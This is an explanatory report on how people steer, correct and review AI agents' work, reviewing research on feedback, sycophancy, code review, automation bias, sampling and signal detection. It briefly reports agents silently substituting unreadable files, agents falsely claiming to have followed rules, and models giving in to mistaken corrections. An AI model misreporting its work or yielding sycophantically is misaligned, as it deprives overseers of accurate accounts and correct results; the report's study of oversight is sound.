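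Better models may also need fewer corrections. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In a conversation that Willison published in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team recalled constantly asking the agent whether it had checked particular files, and described steady improvement with each new model. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

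### Steering work outside software

Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and compare versions before releasing it. Designers and writers have fewer ways to test their work.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of professionals and agents shows why steering can be harder in other fields. The agents wrote programs to do nearly everything, including design work that people do by eye. A designer who watches an agent make a logo may therefore see lines of code and have nothing to react to until the end. If she asks for a picture of each draft, she can point out that the lettering is too thin before the agent has prepared five versions of it.

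Some agents in that study couldn't read a file they had been given, so they searched for another one and carried on. The finished report might look convincing even though it described the wrong data. The most useful feedback in this case is a missing fact, such as where to find a readable copy, but the person can supply it only if the agent reports the problem. Someone overseeing this kind of work should ask early which files the agent has opened.

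Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to program. In Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people in software occupations reached a verified success, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user, in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other occupations. The gap between novices and experts at the task was wider, especially when something went wrong. In those sessions, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of such sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

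These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the task, but they still exaggerate the advantage of expertise by an unknown amount. Claude rated people's expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it, so someone who steered a session out of trouble would look more expert for that reason alone.

### How well models use correct feedback

In experiments for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models used new information surprisingly badly. They split complete requests into pieces. One request asked how long a boy would need to make 60 snowballs, given how fast he made them and how fast they melted. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before he was ready for a snowball fight, then revealed one more fact per message.

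Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces across several messages. It hardly fell when the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces didn't cause the drop. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

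Laban and colleagues found several causes. The models proposed full answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers when new facts arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The exception was translation, where models did as well when they received a document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because a new sentence rarely changes how to translate the earlier ones. In the customer-record job, a remark about one pair of records likewise rarely affects earlier work, but a remark about the matching rule can affect everything the agent has done.

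The simulated users in that experiment supplied missing facts but didn't point out mistakes. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when someone does. A model tried to solve a problem, and if it failed, a second model that knew the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off, below the level a model would have reached if it had used all the feedback. On difficult competition mathematics, even the best models remained 15% to 25% short of that level. In multiple-choice tests, models often chose the same wrong option again after being told it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues examined the problems that the strongest model never solved and found that most of the feedback had been clear and accurate, but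 the model had failed to use it. They ruled out overconfidence and unfamiliar subjects as explanations but didn't find the cause.

Both experiments used models from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer results are more encouraging. When given a full correction, Gemini 3 Flash removed 95.6% of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted. They also collected 1,000 cases in which real users had complained about an answer. The same model dealt with 89% of the complaints when it was shown them and 70% when it wasn't. The complaint results are less certain, because a model did the scoring and people who checked a sample often disagreed with its scores.

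A long conversation is a harder test than one round of feedback on one answer. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models are capable enough for long conversations but perform worse in them because they misunderstand what the user intends. They report a method that significantly reduces this drop in performance. If they are right, stating the purpose of a correction as well as its content should help.

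The colleague also needs to know whether a correction has worked, and he might ask another model to compare the old and new versions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such comparisons unreliable. When Gemini 3 Flash had removed an error only with the help of feedback, a stronger model picked the corrected answer over the faulty one just 54.6% of the time, and it often preferred changes of style. But when the researchers told the stronger model what the error was and asked whether the answer had fixed it, its verdicts agreed closely with people's. The colleague should therefore ask the second model whether any merge still relies on a telephone number alone, rather than which list looks better.

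### Giving in to mistaken feedback

An agent can also fail by accepting a correction that is wrong. Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken opinion **sycophancy**. Suppose the colleague says that "Hartley Ltd" and "Hartley Limited" are different customers. The records have the same tax number, so the agent has good evidence that he is mistaken. If it agrees anyway, it will undo a correct merge, and if it turns his remark into a rule, it will undo every similar merge.

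The experiments on using feedback can't show whether a model gives in to mistaken objections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted an error in every answer, and Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, so a model that accepted every objection would have done well in both. Training a model to score higher on such tests could make it more likely to give in.

Always giving in to the colleague's objections does more harm as the agent gets better. Suppose the colleague objects to 80% of wrong merges and mistakenly to 2% of correct ones.

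| For every 1,000 merges | Agent is right 95% of the time | Agent is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong merges he rightly objects to | 40 | 8 |
| Correct merges he wrongly objects to | 19 | 20 |

If the agent accepts every objection, his feedback removes 40 errors and adds 19 in the first case, a worthwhile improvement. In the second, it removes 8 and adds 20, which leaves the list worse than if he had said nothing. The agent can't tell by itself which objections are right, so it shouldn't ignore them. It should show him the evidence against his correction once ("Both records have the same tax number. Do you still want to separate them?") and then do as he says.

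The agent should also work out the consequences before turning a reviewer's remark into a general rule. If it tells him that the new rule would reverse 85 merges, including 60 he approved yesterday, he will probably notice the mistake. Some matters, such as how the firm treats branches, are his to decide, and on those the agent only needs to check that it has understood him.

### Repairing the work or starting again

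Suppose that the check at merge 180 exposes the telephone rule, and that the agent adopted it at around merge 150. The colleague has three options:

- He can correct the agent in place. It finds every merge whose stated reason relies on a telephone number, undoes it, and carries on.
- He can go back to merge 140, where he last found nothing wrong, add the correction, and have the agent redo the last 40.
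- He can restart from Monday's copy of the database with a better specification and a new session.

Correcting an agent in place keeps the most work, but also leaves its mistaken reasoning in its context. Laban and colleagues measured how much this can matter by testing two 2024 OpenAI models on four kinds of task. Every row of the table describes the same information.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
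|---|---|---|
| As a list in a single request | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Restating everything at the end helped, but the models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they received the same list in a new conversation, most likely because their earlier wrong attempts were still in the old one. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone badly to put everything they have said into one request and send it in a new conversation.

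That advice suits short tasks, where restarting loses almost no work. After several hours, a restart discards the reviews the colleague has already done and what the agent has learned about the records. He can recover some of this by including the approved merges in the new request.

Going back is a compromise, and he has to restore both the database and the conversation. If he restores only the database, the conversation will still contain the agent's telephone rule and a record of merges that no longer exist. If he removes only the later part of the conversation, the agent will find inactive records in the database and nothing in the conversation to show that it created them.

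A small calculation helps with the choice. Let *a* be the time needed to attempt a repair, *p* the chance that it works, and *b* the time a restart would take. If a failed repair leads to a restart anyway, the expected time for trying the repair first is *a* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is less than *b* when

*p* > *a*/*b*.

If a repair takes 10 minutes and a restart takes 40, the repair is worth trying if it has more than a 25% chance of working. Correcting one wrong rule easily passes this test when there is a clear record of where the agent used it. But each failed attempt is a reason to lower the estimated chance of success, since it suggests that the agent has misunderstood something else. The levelling-off that Jiang and colleagues observed is another reason to lower it. A person who has explained the same thing three times should usually write a better request instead of explaining it again.

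The calculation assumes that the colleague will notice if the repair fails. When he can't easily tell, for example because the agent used the bad rule without recording it, going back or restarting is safer than the times alone suggest. If the goal was wrong from the beginning, he should restart, because there is little worth repairing.

### Making a correction last

A correction typed into a conversation can get lost in a long session, and later agents won't see it unless someone saves it.

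Not every correction is worth saving. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real users' complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to anyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected what one person wanted, for example when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. In the customer-record job, the rule about telephone numbers belongs in the office's standing instructions, but the manager's wish for a separate record for each person may apply only to this job. If the rule is important, the administrator should also enforce it by setting the merge tool to refuse pairs with different tax numbers.

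Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a system that automatically saves each correction and retrieves it when a similar case comes up. This changes the agent's behaviour within hours and is easy to reverse. Once the firm has enough corrections, it can use them to train the model. The system also lets an agent work more independently on a skill when people correct it less often, provided a person authorises the change. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking. Their company sells this kind of system. Their pilot was small and relied on another model's scores, so it doesn't show that saved corrections improve real work.

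Amazon Web Services has tried something similar in daily operations. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) covers a team of eight engineers and their work on 232 support tickets over 17 weeks. The team kept a runbook, a set of documents that explain how to diagnose and fix known faults. In the first eight weeks, an agent read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and suggested what to do. In the remaining nine, after the engineers closed a ticket, the agent also compared its advice with what they had done and proposed changes to the runbook, which an engineer had to review.

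This turns a correction into a lasting instruction without asking the engineer to write one from scratch. The review was also necessary, as in one case an engineer rejected a proposed step that involved checking a log file that didn't exist. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own earlier feedback, because that feedback can steer it towards a bad solution.

The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, but the measurements don't show that it worked. D'Antonio and Xie admit that the measurements aren't conclusive, yet they credit the system with helping to resolve incidents faster. Their weekly figures, added up for each phase, suggest otherwise.

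| | Weeks 1–8: agent gives advice | Weeks 9–17: agent also proposes runbook changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average days to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

The engineers updated the runbook less often after the agent began proposing changes, but the proposals didn't necessarily discourage them. The number of tickets had doubled, one fault could produce several tickets, and the runbook may already have covered the most common faults. There was also no comparison team and no data from before the agent arrived. D'Antonio and Xie found that updates tended to lag in the busiest weeks, and concluded that a tool can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates.

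The runbook also grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000, and nobody was responsible for removing outdated advice. The sales office can avoid this by adding a date and a name to each new instruction. When Moss Design moves out of the serviced office, someone will know whom to ask before deleting the note about its telephone number.

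## Reviewing finished work

When the agent has finished, the accounts colleague must decide whether the firm can apply its list of 600 merges to the live database. He checked batches along the way, but some errors appear only in the complete list. For example, the agent may have merged record A with record B in one batch and B with C in another, although A and C belong to different customers. He has more time than someone who approves actions during other work, but the merges are harder to judge because he didn't make them himself.

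### What the reviewer lacks

Someone who merges two records by hand looks at both, so she knows why they belong together and which pairs made her hesitate. A reviewer sees only the result and has to work out the reasons. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to spend "quite a bit of time" understanding a program an agent had written just to change a font size. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Bainbridge's point that skills decline without practice also applies, since the reviewer no longer merges records.

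Review can work well when the reviewer has first-hand knowledge. *For the record*, a survey of research on software that drafts medical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps that a clinician who checks a note can often remember the consultation. But omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The accounts colleague, for example, could read the agent's whole list of proposed duplicates without learning about one that it missed.

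Corrections create more to review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to go through the code again after every fix, because an agent asked to fix one problem may also change other parts of the program. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

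### When the work grows faster than the number of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A merged pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes and the company accepts. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

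The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests that... | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
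| a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so nearly all the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Counting reversals, for example, misses mistakes that nobody has noticed.

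The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis. It set few limits on AI spending and strongly encouraged use of the tools, so the researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry. In their main estimate, AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, which accounts for only part of the doubling. In contrast to Zhong's result, AI-written pull requests at this company went through no more rounds of review than others, though they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

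Two other studies also found signs of less thorough review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, both on code with traces of AI use and on code without them. The researchers see this as a sign of reduced attention, although comments per line would also fall if code became longer for the same function. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

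Firms that don't write software can run into the same problem. If the sales office has agents clean up its supplier and product records in the same month as its customer records, the accounts colleague will have three lists to review and no extra time.

### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers show how experienced people cope with too much to review. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the paper appeared in June 2026. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

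The developers described four kinds of oversight work but gave them unequal attention. Some set detailed controls beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. When planning with the agent, they divided large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. They rarely monitored the agent live, probably because small tasks finished quickly. They said the most about reviewing the work afterward, and how closely they reviewed it depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that colleagues would rely on, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

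In later review, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations, on the assumption that problems would stand out
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can examine everything a fast agent produces. That seems right, but each one depends on an assumption that the reviewer can check.

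Relying on the plan assumes that the agent followed it. One of the developers said that an agent may make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. An agent also writes its plan before it has met all the difficulties. If the plan is to match customer records by tax number and 90 records don't have one, the agent has to handle those records in some other way, which the plan won't show. The agent's closing report may not help either, since agents under pressure to finish have falsely claimed to have kept to the rules. The colleague can test the plan by checking some of the merges, including a few with missing tax numbers, to see whether the records support the rule the agent was supposed to use.

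### What programmers miss when the tests pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) directly examines the practice of relying on passed tests and skimming. Thirty-six programmers, aged 19 to 35, completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks in two others, and code that visibly failed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Smart glasses recorded where the participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing.

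Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). This rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, wouldn't either.

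The researchers traced how far each review got.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
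| Fixed the defect after a well-aimed check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

Participants produced evidence that would expose a hidden defect in 35 of the 71 cases and fixed the defect in 26 of those, although the researchers write in their conclusion that participants never produced such evidence. The most common failure was a check too general to reveal anything.

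All 71 defective programs had passed their tests, so passing didn't guarantee correct code. The evidence against skimming is a little weaker. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but part of that difference is the time the repair took. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

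Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their review had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failed reviews, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was more informative, at least when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. However, finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. Eye movements and physical signals didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from failed ones.

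More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants understood the evidence better. One participant had begun to suspect a trap, so the later figure may be higher than a firm should expect in ordinary work. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people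 contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be due to chance.

These were brief exercises with planted errors, and participants had little at stake. Results might be better for a professional reviewing familiar code and worse for someone reading a much longer program.

### Trusting a system on unfamiliar subjects

People most need AI's help on subjects they know little about, where they are also least able to judge its work. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had released a feature written in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit" to him.

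Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. But if neither agent knows how the firm treats branches, both may make the same mistake and merge Leeds with York.

Medicine offers a stricter test of automation bias, because researchers can compare a doctor's reasoning with an agreed standard. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, designed a randomized trial of physicians using GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult the model. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly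 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The course therefore didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The difference in scores could also reflect both good suggestions helping the first group and bad ones misleading the second.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a clearer idea of how much expertise protects people. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from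 82.3% to 45.5%.

Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown.

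In the customer-record job, a second model could similarly mark merges as doubtful, and the colleague could read those first. He still shouldn't assume the unmarked merges are correct.

### A review procedure

Polished presentation can make a review less thorough. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, had an agent draft software design documents at a large industrial company. The agent's documents scored an average of 89% for structure and completeness, compared with 58% for documents from before the new tools, but the scoring didn't cover whether the designs were sound. Of the 13 practitioners they interviewed, 11 rejected using agent output without human review. One warned that reviewers might skip the review because the output looked so polished.

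The accounts colleague should therefore start with the manager's request before reading the agent's summary. For each requirement and limit, he writes down what would show that the agent had met it. The automatic checks on the output already cover some requirements, such as keeping every order exactly once. If he and the manager set aside pairs they had already judged, he can also check whether the agent found the duplicates among them.

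Next he inspects what changed. A program can compare Monday's copy of the database with the finished one and list every altered field. If he asks for a correction and the comparison shows that 12 merges changed, he can read just those 12 and rerun the automatic checks on everything. Without the comparison, he would have to trust the agent's statement that it had changed nothing else.

Then he tests edge cases. As the refund example shows, a useful test would give a different result if the work were wrong. He might look at two companies that share a serviced office, a company that changed its name, a customer without a tax number, and any group of three or more records that the agent merged into one. He should decide the right answer for each before he sees what the agent did. Klatt and colleagues recommend concentrating review where the agent had to infer beyond the material it was given,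 so he should also read every merge that rests on an assumption.

That leaves many merges that look routine. Judging the whole list would take 20 hours, so he checks a random sample.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose he checks a random 100 of the 600 merges and finds nothing wrong. The other 500 could still include wrong merges. The question is how many there could be before a clean sample would be surprising.

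If *W* of the 600 merges are wrong, the first of them has a 500 in 600 chance of falling outside his sample. If it does, the next has a 499 in 599 chance, and so on. The chance that he sees none of them is

(500/600) × (499/599) × … × ((501 − *W*)/(601 − *W*)).

The chance of a clean sample is 5.2% with 16 wrong merges and 4.3% with 17. The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any number that would produce a clean sample no more than 5% of the time, so he can rule out 17 or more wrong merges, but not 16. This doesn't mean that 16 merges are probably wrong, since he would also see a clean sample if there were no errors at all.

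A larger sample rules out more, but certainty is expensive.

| Merges checked, none wrong | Time at two minutes each | Wrong merges ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 34 or more |
| 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 17 or more |
| 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 or more |
| 300 | 10 hours | 5 or more |
| 570 | 19 hours | 1 or more |

If he finds one wrong merge among the 100, he can rule out only 27 or more wrong merges. He should then find out why the agent made that merge and check every other merge made for the same reason. This will probably find more errors than another random sample would.

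The calculation requires a random sample. He can't use the first 100 merges, because the agent may have made more mistakes later, or 100 that the agent picked as examples. The result applies only to the version he sampled, so if the agent then reworks the list, he needs to check the changes or draw a new sample.

### When a sample is not enough

The firm has to decide whether it can accept 16 wrong merges. It probably can for a mailing list, especially if the old records still exist. A hospital merging patient files could not accept them, so its staff should either check every merge or leave doubtful files separate.

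Random samples are also bad at finding rare kinds of error. If only 12 of the 600 merges involve companies that share a serviced office, a sample of 100 contains two of them on average and has an 11% chance of containing none. The colleague should read all 12 and use the sample for the rest.

The arithmetic also holds only if he recognises every wrong merge he sees. If he would notice only half of them, a clean sample of 100 rules out only about 35 or more wrong merges, twice the earlier figure. If he lacks the knowledge to judge the pairs, someone else should do the review, because a larger sample would help little.

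A reviewer who checks only a sample of the agent's merges can't tell how many duplicates it missed. To estimate that, he also needs to sample customer records the agent left alone and search the database for a match to each one. This takes longer per record, but without it, an agent that merged only the 50 easiest pairs would pass his review perfectly.

Sampling suits work made up of many similar, separate decisions. It suits a contract or a computer program less well, because one clause or line can change the effect of all the others. A lawyer who reads a random sixth of a contract and finds no mistakes still can't tell the client that it is safe to sign.

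## Measuring whether the oversight works

If the accounts colleague finds no errors in a sample of merges, that is reassuring only if he would have recognised a wrong one. So far the firm has assumed he would. His approvals can't confirm it, because they look the same whether he studied the records or clicked through them.

### What each research method can show

Researchers use six main methods to study people who oversee AI.

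| Method | Earlier example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 17 developers describing how they supervise agents | What people do and why, including things nobody thought to ask about | How common a practice is, or whether it works |
| Surveys | 203 developers reporting how often they approve actions without close review | How common a habit is among those who answer | What people actually do, or what causes it |
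| Usage logs | Anthropic's records of when people interrupt Claude Code | Behaviour in real work, on a large scale | Faults that nobody noticed |
| Planted errors | 1,053 testers who each saw one dangerous command | The share of known faults that people catch | How people handle faults unlike the planted ones |
| Sensors | Smart glasses and watches worn by 36 programmers | Where people look and how their bodies respond | Whether they understood what they saw |
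| Simulated users | A language model answering a coding agent's questions | How an agent behaves in many repeatable conversations | How real people would respond |

Interviews and experiments work best together. The interviews showed that developers treat passed tests as a guarantee, and the experiment with smart glasses measured how many hidden defects programmers missed when the tests passed. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who conducted the interviews, point out that controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks. Most participants in their own study were Microsoft staff, because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies hesitate to take part.

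Sensor readings are especially hard to interpret. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate as they programmed with and without AI. With AI, one measure of brain activity was lower in the first task, and students blinked more in the second. Both changes are consistent with lower mental engagement, but the paper reports each for only one of the two tasks. A less engaged student may still be relying on the AI sensibly, and the readings can't show whether the student would have caught a fault.

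### Real people and simulated users

Much research on agents involves no people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that the field concentrates on what coding agents can do alone. The usual tests record whether the finished code passed, but not whether the agent understood the user, let the user redirect it, or produced something the user could check. Wang and colleagues want researchers to measure these qualities directly, along with how well an agent learns from earlier sessions.

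Wang and colleagues argue that even if AI soon writes all code, people will still have to specify and judge it, because many decisions depend on taste or on information that only one person has. They also argue that training agents to work alone won't automatically make them good collaborators, in response to the view that developers should improve agents' abilities first and leave people's needs to product designers. The paper argues for different priorities but doesn't test whether changing them would produce better oversight.

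A third objection is that studies with people cost too much. Wang and colleagues accept simulated users as part of the answer, but say that models told to "act like a human" are too alike and too cooperative. They suggest building better simulated users from records of how developers behave.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 simulated users do the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also reports that simulated users were more polite than people and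 asked more questions.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues still defend simulation because it is fast and repeatable. They recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. They warn that their results may not extend to coding.

Simulated users can be more useful for training assistants when they are fitted to real users' messages. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a model that played a user and another with a model fitted to such messages. In a study of 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained version 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and preferred the second to the untrained version 58% of the time. On a separate test, the second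 assistant's advantage over the first was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, with no clear advantage in mathematics or coding.

These results support using simulated users to develop agents, as long as people check the conclusions. They give weaker support for using simulated users to study oversight, because neither experiment tested whether a simulated user overlooks the same faults as a person. The firm could use a simulated user to check that the agent stops at each checkpoint and sends a complete request, but it would still have to test the accounts colleague himself.

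### Why an approval rate says little about quality

Careful and careless reviewers can both produce an approval rate like the 97% that Anthropic reported. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are faulty. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random without reading any has the same rate, but on average stops about one faulty request and 29 sound ones.

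If *p* is the share of requests that are faulty, *H* the share of faulty requests the reviewer rejects and *F* the share of sound requests he wrongly rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

The firm knows only the left side, and many combinations of *p*, *H* and *F* give the same result. Treating a high approval rate as evidence of trust or of a wish to be left alone can therefore be a mistake. When Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig, the agent that learns when to ask, they set it to prefer fewer check-ins for any developer who approved at least 90% of its actions. Under that rule, the perfect reviewer would have fewer chances to stop a fault.

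### Separating ability from readiness to object

A catch rate is more informative, but a reviewer can raise it by rejecting more. **Signal detection theory** deals with this by separating **sensitivity**, which is how well the reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones, from the **criterion**, which is how much evidence of a fault he needs before he objects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and notes that poor displays, too little time, inattention and a lack of training can keep people from noticing signs of a problem.

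The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion. If the impressions in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

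Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. The criterion is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where a lower value means that the reviewer objects more readily.

Take two invented reviewers who each judge 600 merges, 30 of them wrong. Both catch 60% of the wrong merges.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong merges caught | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
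| Right merges rejected | 57 of 570 (10%) | 228 of 570 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 ≈ 0.5 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.5 | 0 |

A firm that looked only at catch rates would think A and B were equally good. But if each saw a wrong merge beside a right one and had to pick the wrong one, A would choose correctly about 86% of the time and B about 64%. If A were willing to reject 40% of right merges, as B does, he would catch 90% of the wrong ones.

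If A did that, he would catch 9 more wrong merges but reject 171 more right ones, so the change is worthwhile only if missing a wrong merge costs the firm more than 19 times as much as rejecting a right one. The firm can alter his criterion by telling him what each mistake costs. B needs better information, more knowledge of the customers, or a different job, because telling him to be stricter or more lenient won't solve his problem.

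Overall accuracy can be even more misleading than the catch rate. A judges 88.5% of the 600 merges correctly, while someone who approves everything judges 95% correctly. The measure that Wang, Yang and colleagues propose for checking an agent's work has this problem, because it is based on how often a person's judgement agrees with the correct one. When faults are rare, a careless reviewer can score well on it.

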